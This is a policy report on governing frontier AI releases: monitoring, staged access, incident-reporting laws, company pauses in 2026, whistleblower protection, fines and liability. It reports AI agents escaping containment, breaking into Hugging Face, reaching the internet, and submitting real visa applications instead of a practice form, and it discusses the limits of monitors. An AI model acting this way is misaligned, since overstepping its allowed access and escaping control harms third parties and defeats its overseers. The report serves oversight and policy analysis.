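|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers without live internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | The internet, OpenAI's Slack messages, its source code and internal systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

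OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm during research, when a model may not have finished its safety training and researchers may run it on a larger scale than any customer would. OpenAI once ran 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem. It also keeps using teams of its strongest models to try to break out of its isolated systems, so that staff can find the gaps first.

Before employees can use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can tell what it is doing. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of real programming work to show how the new model would behave. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests and reviews the alerts that monitors raised while employees were using the model.

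Staff use of a model before public release deserves scrutiny because it can reveal new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that this happened during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. A single check before public release might have come too late to protect the company's own systems, or might have missed the failures altogether.

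These reviews can delay a product. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI has postponed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company wasn't yet ready to meet its own safety standards. But OpenAI still decides whether a model passes its reviews.

A check also has to lead to action quickly. In September, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a configuration error, which led to one of the year's pauses in training. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but this makes little difference if people spend two hours deciding whether to give the order. The more important change is that the system now pauses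 the work automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet.

### Anthropic's two clocks

Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis of a riskier internal model, counted from the day it finds the model to be riskier, not from its first use. Suppose M's developer followed the same rule, gave M to its staff on 1 March and reached the finding on 20 March. It could publish as late as 19 April, after seven weeks of use. Anthropic also promises to review its decisions to use such models internally in its next risk report and state whether they still appear reasonable. This review could improve later decisions, but it can't prevent harm from the original ones.

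In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making AI more capable. The delay applies to the use most likely to make the next model arrive sooner. Fourteen days is about as long as METR had to assess Claude Mythos 5.1, so it is enough for automated tests and a short outside review but far too short for a laboratory trial. The delay is useful only if someone tests the model during it and a bad result extends it.

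AISI expects more of this work to happen before release. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) finds that progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, especially because risks now emerge during development. AISI wants to work with developers on the technical practices and controls it considers most urgent. It hopes these will later inform formal standards, but it isn't seeking to make them compulsory.

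British legislators are less satisfied with voluntary practice. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed controls on training and internal deployment, including enforceable containment, among the gaps in British regulation. Without such controls, M's developer could drop its new checks if it decided they were slowing it down.

### Staged release and trusted access

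In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and can stop at each one. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing larger versions over nine months while it looked for signs of misuse. Under trusted access, the developer lets particular people use more of a model's abilities after checking who they are and why they need access. OpenAI does this with Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences.

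The stages limit the damage from a mistake, but they reveal common faults much better than rare ones. Suppose M's developer opens M to a tenth of its expected users for a month. If the full user base would make 20,000 malicious attempts a year, this group should make about 167 in the month. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that even one succeeds is about 15%, so the developer would probably see nothing wrong and widen access. If a faulty filter lets 5% of dangerous requests through, at least one success is almost certain, and the developer can find the fault if it notices. Criminals may also wait until everyone has access before they try anything or share what they have learned.

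Trusted access reduces the number of attackers, but the people who pass the checks are often the most skilled. The FBI concluded that a researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He would have passed almost any check on his employer and qualifications. M's developer should therefore keep monitoring vetted users and give each laboratory only the abilities it needs. The developer also has to protect their accounts, because a criminal could steal a login instead of passing the checks.

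Vetting also burdens honest users. A famous university can prove what it does more easily than a small laboratory in a poor country, though the laboratory might benefit more from M. A developer could reduce this unfairness by letting recognised scientific bodies vouch for smaller laboratories, but it would then depend on those bodies' judgement.

### What would reopen the decision

After release, OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for cyber and biological misuse, attempts to copy a model's abilities, and models that misbehave on their own. The agents and reviewers can combine evidence from several accounts, which real-time filters often can't do. For example, a question about growing bacteria may look harmless until reviewers see that the same person has asked about aerosols from another account.

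Rare misuse is hard to find among so much ordinary use. Suppose M handles 10 million conversations a day and its monitor wrongly flags 1 in 10,000, which is 1,000 false alarms a day. The 20,000 malicious attempts a year come to about 55 a day, so even if the monitor catches all of them, only about 1 flag in 19 is real. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss real ones too quickly. A less sensitive monitor would reduce their work but miss more attackers.

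AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and have poorly understood limits, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops. A month without signs of misuse in M's logs is therefore weak evidence that nobody misused M.

M's developer should decide before launch which findings would reopen the release decision. One confirmed case of a user getting a workable plan should reopen it, because that would contradict the red team's result. New agent software that lets M complete work it failed at in the novice trial should also reopen it, even if no misuse has occurred yet. Dynamic safety cases automate some of this by linking measurements to the claims they support. The developer should also name the person who can restrict M immediately after such a finding, without waiting for a meeting with sales staff.

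User complaints can matter as much as measurements. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users found that it had started to flatter them and agree with even their bad ideas. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests and in a small user trial, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. This was easy because OpenAI still had the previous version and ran the model on its own servers.

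### Who can take a model back

A developer that hosts its own model can refuse dangerous requests, close accounts, switch off a tool, return to an older version or take the model offline. Taking it offline is harder when customers depend on it. If hospitals run their records through M, switching it off without warning could hurt patients, so the developer should have a safer version ready to take over.

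Public authorities' powers vary much more. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine it for refusing. In the United States, the Commerce Department's use of export controls had a similar effect on Anthropic in June, but export control law wasn't designed for that purpose. A state can ask a court for an order. In Britain, the parliamentary committee lists a "power to stop" among the missing powers.

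None of these powers can bring back weights that a developer has published. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly online. Meta could ask websites to remove the files, but it could not delete the copies on people's own computers. People can also use such copies without sending their conversations to the developer, so the developer can no longer monitor how the model is used or withdraw it.

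*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes how a University of Toronto team showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If a criminal released such a worm, no AI company could stop it by closing an account.

Publishing M's weights would therefore mean accepting the risk from every tool and technique that anyone later combines with M. A developer that wants to publish them could first offer M from its own servers for a year, then test it again with the best tools available and all its safeguards removed. Publication would still be irreversible, but the developer would know more when it decided. Publication has benefits, since outsiders can study the model and users don't depend on one company. These benefits would still be available after a year, although a rival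 may have taken some of the customers by then.

### Approving later changes in advance

Constant updates create a problem for any authority that approves models. Reviewing every update would be slow, but if the authority reviewed none, its approval would soon apply to a product that no longer exists. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a useful solution for medical devices that contain AI.

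In December 2022, Congress let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The FDA's guidance divides such a plan into three parts:

1. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make.
2. It sets out how it will develop, test and introduce each change, including the results a new version must achieve.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, and how it will control the risks.

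For example, a manufacturer of software that finds tumours on scans might plan to retrain it on images from new hospitals. Under the plan, the manufacturer can introduce the new version without another application only if it meets the agreed accuracy on the agreed test. A change outside the plan, such as using the software to choose a treatment, would normally need a new review.

A plan for M could allow weekly changes to its filters if each new version blocks every earlier attack and 500 new ones. The plan could exclude further training of M, connections to laboratory equipment and publication of the weights. An official would then review the changes most likely to increase the danger, while the developer could fix a jailbreak the same day.

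This would work better for filters than for models. A tumour detector has one job, and its manufacturer can say in advance what a good result looks like. M's developer can't list all the abilities that further training might add, so it can't agree on tests for them. The FDA's approach also covers only changes the manufacturer makes. If attackers discover a new technique, M becomes more dangerous without any update, and the developer has to find out through monitoring or a report.

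### What developers must report

Governments have written incident-reporting rules so that they don't have to rely on companies to volunteer information about incidents. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes the newest set of rules, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
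| Trigger | Harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control or theft of weights that causes death or injury; a model that deceives its developer outside a test in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control or theft of weights that causes death or injury | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches |
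| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Without undue delay; under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other harms |
| Power to investigate and act | The Office of Emergency Services reviews reports; the attorney general can investigate and sue | A state office receives reports; the attorney general can sue | The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and order restrictions |

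New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is the shortest, but it is less useful if too few incidents trigger it. The law defines a catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If M gave someone a workable plan and police arrested them before they bought any materials, M's developer would probably not have to report it under either state's law, even though the near miss would be some of the best evidence available about M's safeguards.

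The public may learn little even from incidents that companies report. New York and California both exempt the reports from their public records laws. This protects details that attackers could use, but also makes it harder for other developers to fix the same weakness. California plans to publish anonymised annual summaries, which may help if they contain enough detail.

### The Hugging Face incident

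The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents was an early test of these rules. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September, compares what the rules required afterwards. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an outside investigation or make developers share what they learn with the rest of the industry. New York's law wasn't yet in force, and its reporting trigger would probably have excluded the incident as well.

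*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable under EU law but that future ones may not be. The EU's reporting triggers are wider than the states', but most still depend on serious harm. An agent that breaks out, explores and leaves could reveal the same weakness without causing serious harm.

A reporting deadline helps only after somebody notices the incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, says that by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. If Hugging Face had also missed the intrusion, OpenAI might not have known there was anything to report. Good reporting therefore depends on good monitoring, but the laws regulate reporting much more than monitoring.

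California sued OpenAI under general state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) reports that the suit claims OpenAI disclosed only 28 of at least 80 incidents. No court has tested these allegations yet, but the dispute over the number of incidents would be much easier to settle if the law had defined what counts as an incident and required companies to keep a record.

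The publicity did lead companies to look harder for incidents. Matias and Zhang write that developers soon identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. In September, OpenAI described six more incidents of its own and introduced a process for staff to report problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In October, Anthropic revealed that in May and August a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website instead of filling out a practice form. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that Anthropic reported this to the government itself and that none of the applications went through.

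A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put an official in charge of designing a disclosure process. The day after that appointment, three federal agencies published practices for handling incidents during training, but these are voluntary. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) said that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

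### GovAI's seven reforms

GovAI recommends that legislators change the rules in seven ways:

1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to tell which AI agent did something and who is responsible for it.
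5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test "safe harbor" arrangements, which encourage early and candid reports by giving the company some legal protection.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would probably have brought the Hugging Face incident within California's law. The third and fifth depend on each other, since an investigator can do little if the developer has deleted its logs. The fourth would help a victim such as Hugging Face, which may see an attack without knowing whose model is behind it.

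A duty to report near misses could produce thousands of trivial reports if it covered every dangerous request that M refuses. A workable rule might cover any failure of a safeguard that the developer was relying on, even if no harm followed. M's developer would then have to report a jailbreak that produced a workable plan, but not one that produced a textbook diagram.

Safe harbor is the hardest of the seven to get right. After California's lawsuit, a company's lawyers have more reason to advise it to say as little as possible. Aviation has a partial solution. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI could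 reduce the penalty for a company that reports a failure promptly. Victims could still sue, and the company would lose the protection if it knew about the fault and did nothing.

NASA also receives reports from many airlines, so it can notice that pilots keep making the same mistake. An AI regulator could do this only if enough developers reported in a similar format. The system would also need reports about open models, as Matias and Zhang argue. Many of those would have to come from users and victims, because the developer can't see what its model is doing.

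## Whether frameworks hold when following them is costly

Reporting a near miss makes a model safer only if the developer then fixes the problem, which may mean delaying a product while a rival sells its own. The record so far is mixed. In 2025 several companies were late with safety documents that would have cost them little, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted some of their most expensive work.

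### How firm the written promises are

A promise can hold under pressure only if people can tell when a company has broken it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria based on Campos and colleagues' proposal for managing AI risk. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

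Many of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often don't make clear who has the final say. If M's developer promises only that it "may consider" a pause, it can sell M the next day without breaking that promise. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%. The gap between the best practice and the median is widest for governance, where the best practice scores 75% and the median is 20%. Appointing a risk officer requires no new science, so low scores for governance are harder to excuse than low scores for estimating risk.

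Stelling and colleagues rated written commitments, so a company could score well and ignore its framework, or score badly and be careful in practice. Scoring also took judgement, although they published their reasons for all 780 scores. The people who applied the scale, and most of those who designed it, work at SaferAI. Developers score higher on it if they set numerical risk limits, which few do. The scores also predate Anthropic dropping its pause commitment and OpenAI deciding to let individual leaders veto a training run.

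### Late documents and a dispute over wording

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before it published a model card, a short document on a model's abilities and safety tests. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, a longer document of the same kind, saying the model was not a frontier model. xAI missed its own May deadline for a finished framework and released Grok 4 in July without a safety report. It published both documents in August.

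None of this violated California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Reports were voluntary before the law, but a large developer that releases a new frontier model in California without one now risks a penalty.

The first public dispute under the law came within weeks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI said it had complied, reading the framework as requiring those safeguards only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing state law.

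Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. Until a court decides, a company with a vague framework has a better defence than one with a precise framework. Because the law lets companies write their own rules, this gives them an incentive to write vague ones.

### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence that companies will accept real costs comes from the second half of 2026.

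| Company | What it stopped | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's test results |
| Anthropic, summer | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents, including unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access |
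| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | To improve security and alignment |

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* gives the dates of the September pause. The company has also said its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total figure.

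Only the August pause was required by a written rule. OpenAI's framework committed it to halting development when a model reached the Critical level. Anthropic's policy required neither of its delays, and Dario Amodei presented the November delay as a choice that no incident had prompted. The delays are evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes restrain themselves, but weaker evidence that its framework would restrain leaders who wanted to proceed.

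Outsiders also learned of Anthropic's summer pause late. In August the company argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company disclosed its own pause about two weeks later. The pause had lasted several weeks, so Anthropic was probably holding back some training while it made that argument. A rival that might have matched the pause couldn't have known about it before the disclosure.

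It is hard to judge how much OpenAI gave up by pausing training in September. Nine days earlier, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of Astra had left the company short of computing power and that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position gives up less by pausing training if it can use the same chips to serve customers.

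In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei considers Anthropic's November delay very substantial because leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep finding better methods through other research while the training run is delayed.

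Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research could matter more. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept the wait the whole time AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. These forecasts are very uncertain, but the comparison between the two measures depends less on the exact dates.

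A delay that barely slows the field can still cost the company a lot if customers leave for a rival whose model arrives six weeks earlier, so Lifland's estimate is a poor measure of Anthropic's sacrifice. Such a delay can also be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the time to protect its weights, which was one of its main reasons for the delay. The estimate does suggest that the public can't rely on delays of this size for much more time to prepare.

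All four stops lasted weeks. The harder test would be a gap in safeguards that takes a year to close while competitors keep selling.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

Several frameworks let a company adjust its safeguards to what its rivals do. OpenAI's exception applies if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Suppose M's filters let through 1 malicious attempt in 1,000, and a rival's let through 1 in 100. Under such an exception, M's developer could loosen its filters to let through 1 in 110 and still be more protective than the rival. With 20,000 attempts a year, successful attempts with M would rise from 20 to about 180.

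The developer could defend this if nearly all the extra attackers would otherwise have succeeded with the rival's model. OpenAI requires that loosening its safeguards doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, so it would have to judge where attackers would otherwise have gone, with little evidence. Two companies with OpenAI's exception can't keep loosening their safeguards in response to each other indefinitely, since each would have to stay stricter than the other, but a careless third company could lead both to loosen theirs.

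Some of Anthropic's clauses work in the opposite direction. Besides the narrow commitments to delay that it kept in 2026, it promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if that safeguard is clearly better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost, but it says it "will not necessarily delay" development or deployment while it catches up.

The main argument for clauses that let a company loosen its safeguards is that a company that promised to hold back even when others did not might lose customers while doing little for safety. A company may also be more willing to promise strict safeguards if it knows that others will have to do the same. The objection is that these clauses apply when competition is most intense, and the company decides whether they apply. Clauses that require restraint may rarely apply. One of Anthropic's commitments to delay applies only when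 the company has a clear lead, but by Amodei's account the leading companies are seldom far enough apart for that.

Competition can sometimes strengthen safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy responsible practices to win staff and customers. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. This probably works best for practices that are visible and affordable, such as admitting outside assessors, because an applicant can't easily see whether a company would give up a year of sales for safety.

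Companies could avoid the problem by pausing together. Siddiqui reports that Sam Altman raised this at a staff meeting in September, though agreeing with rivals might be difficult. Competition law could also be an obstacle, because authorities are often suspicious when rivals agree to hold back products. A government could solve this by authorising a safety agreement or imposing the pause itself.

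### Who checks the people taking the risk

Many banks and other large companies separate the people responsible for risks from those who monitor the risks and those who audit the whole process, much as the EU's code of practice does. The Institute of Internal Auditors calls this the three lines model. The auditors report to the board.

At M's developer, the head of product would argue for launching M. The risk team would ask whether 3,000 failed attacks are enough, and the auditors would check that the red team's log is complete and that the filters cover all traffic.

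The three lines model doesn't always prevent misconduct. The American bank Wells Fargo had risk managers and internal auditors while its employees opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. But by late 2025, most AI companies hadn't promised even the model's basic structure. In Stelling and colleagues' ratings, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described an executive in charge of risk in any detail.

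Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer still both helps make decisions and rules on whether they were allowed. The officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves deployment decisions and receives reports that the company has broken the policy. Anthropic reduces the conflict between these roles by letting staff report possible violations to an executive outside the officer's chain of command, and by also sending complaints about the officer to a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on possible violations.

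About once a year, Anthropic also hires an outside reviewer to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could find that a risk report was published late, but wouldn't assess whether the report's "low" rating was right.

A board committee can have much stronger powers. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a commitment that the company's Safety and Security Committee could halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee can act before anyone is hurt, and OpenAI made the commitment to public officials, so the company can't remove it by quietly revising a framework.

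Such a power may be difficult to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. A committee that blocked a popular product could face similar pressure, so it would help if the committee had already published the conditions under which it would intervene.

### Staff who object

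Employees often notice a broken promise before a board or regulator does. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded that he personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, but judged current models low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left his company and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

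A resignation can draw attention to a problem, but the company then loses someone who might have stopped the next one. Legal protection is supposed to let people raise concerns without having to leave. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. They can report serious dangers or violations of the law to others inside the company, to the attorney general or to federal authorities.

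Suppose an engineer who routes customer traffic discovers that some of it bypasses M's filters. Handling safety incidents may not be part of the engineer's job, so SB 53 might not protect them. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but mainly when they report suspected lawbreaking, and a dangerous gap in M's filters might not be illegal. Even employees whom SB 53 protects can win only court orders and legal fees (Regulatory Oversight, 2025), which would do little to make up for a lost career.

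OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni exposed another gap. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that, by his account, OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the three said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. OpenAI said that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not published enough detail for outsiders to judge.

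The law probably wouldn't protect them in either case. California protects disclosures to the government or within the company, but not to private outsiders, according to a post by Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). He thinks disclosures to outside safety groups probably shouldn't be protected. A general right to share confidential files with any such group would be too broad, since a leak could help a thief or a competitor. But companies now invite assessors to find problems, and an employee who answers their questions candidly could still be fired. Legislators could protect disclosures to assessors the company has admitted, as long as the material stays within the agreed secure systems.

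### Fines, orders and lawsuits

Outside authorities have different powers, and only some can affect a release before harm occurs.

| Law | Main consequences | What it can do before harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | Penalise a missing report or a broken framework, without blocking the release |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Much the same as California's law |
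| EU AI Act | Up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as well as impose fines |
| California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws | $2,500 per violation, surrender of profits, court orders | Change future conduct if a court grants an order in time |

Suppose M's developer has annual revenue of $1 billion, and M will earn $1 million a day. By skipping a safeguard it promised, the developer could release M 45 days early and earn an extra $45 million. A single violation of SB 53 would cost at most $1 million, and the EU's maximum would be $30 million. Even if the developer were certain to pay both, it would still gain $14 million. An order to withdraw M after ten days would cut the extra income to $10 million, so the EU's power to restrict M could deter the developer more than its power to fine.

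*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. The law's small fines fit that purpose. They may be enough to make a company file a report, but they are unlikely to make it give up a profitable launch.

Enforcement has just begun. California's largest case so far, its November suit over the Hugging Face break-in, relies on the older laws in the last row of the table. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models under strict control while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If a court agrees, a voluntary promise could become enforceable because the company advertised it. This would strengthen existing promises but could also lead companies to promise less.

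The penalties depend on how the court counts violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of the 80 alleged losses of control were one violation, the total would be $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If the court counted every misleading statement to every customer, the total could be very large. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing, based on more than 200,000 violations.

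Eight other state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida did in June. Tech Policy Press reported that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". These cases concern harm that the states say has already happened, though a court order could still affect later versions. California's suit also came four months after the break-in and after OpenAI had released Astra.

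### Liability and insurance

The prospect of paying damages can make a developer more careful before a release, but it works badly when the damages would exceed what the developer is worth. Suppose a catastrophe involving M would kill 10,000 people, and courts valued each death at $10 million. The damages would be $100 billion. At the upper bound on M's risk, 0.002 a year, the expected harm would be $200 million a year. But a developer worth $20 billion could pay no more than that, so its own expected loss would be at most $40 million a year. It would have no financial reason to spend $100 million a year on safeguards that removed the whole risk, even though they would prevent twice their cost in expected harm.

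Victims would also have to prove that M contributed to the attack. That would be hard if the attacker had used several models or a published copy that kept no logs.

Insurance could make a developer face some of the cost earlier, because an insurer can demand better safeguards or refuse cover before M goes on sale. But the developer can ignore a refusal unless customers, investors or the law require insurance. Insurers have also been wary of covering AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from general business liability cover.

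The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Since 1957 the Price–Anderson Act has required reactor operators to have cover for accidents. It later added a pool that all operators pay into if an accident exceeds one operator's cover. In return, the law limits their liability. A similar pool for AI would give developers a reason to watch one another, since each might have to pay for a rival's mistake. But a liability cap would leave the public to pay for damage above the cap in the worst disasters.

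An insurer would also need to estimate the risk, which it can't do with much confidence from M's tests. If it charged for the upper bound of the risk, $1 billion of cover would cost at least $2 million a year. If M's developer could show that the risk was no more than 1 in 10,000 a year, that minimum would fall to $100,000. The developer could then save up to $1.9 million a year by paying for better tests before release.
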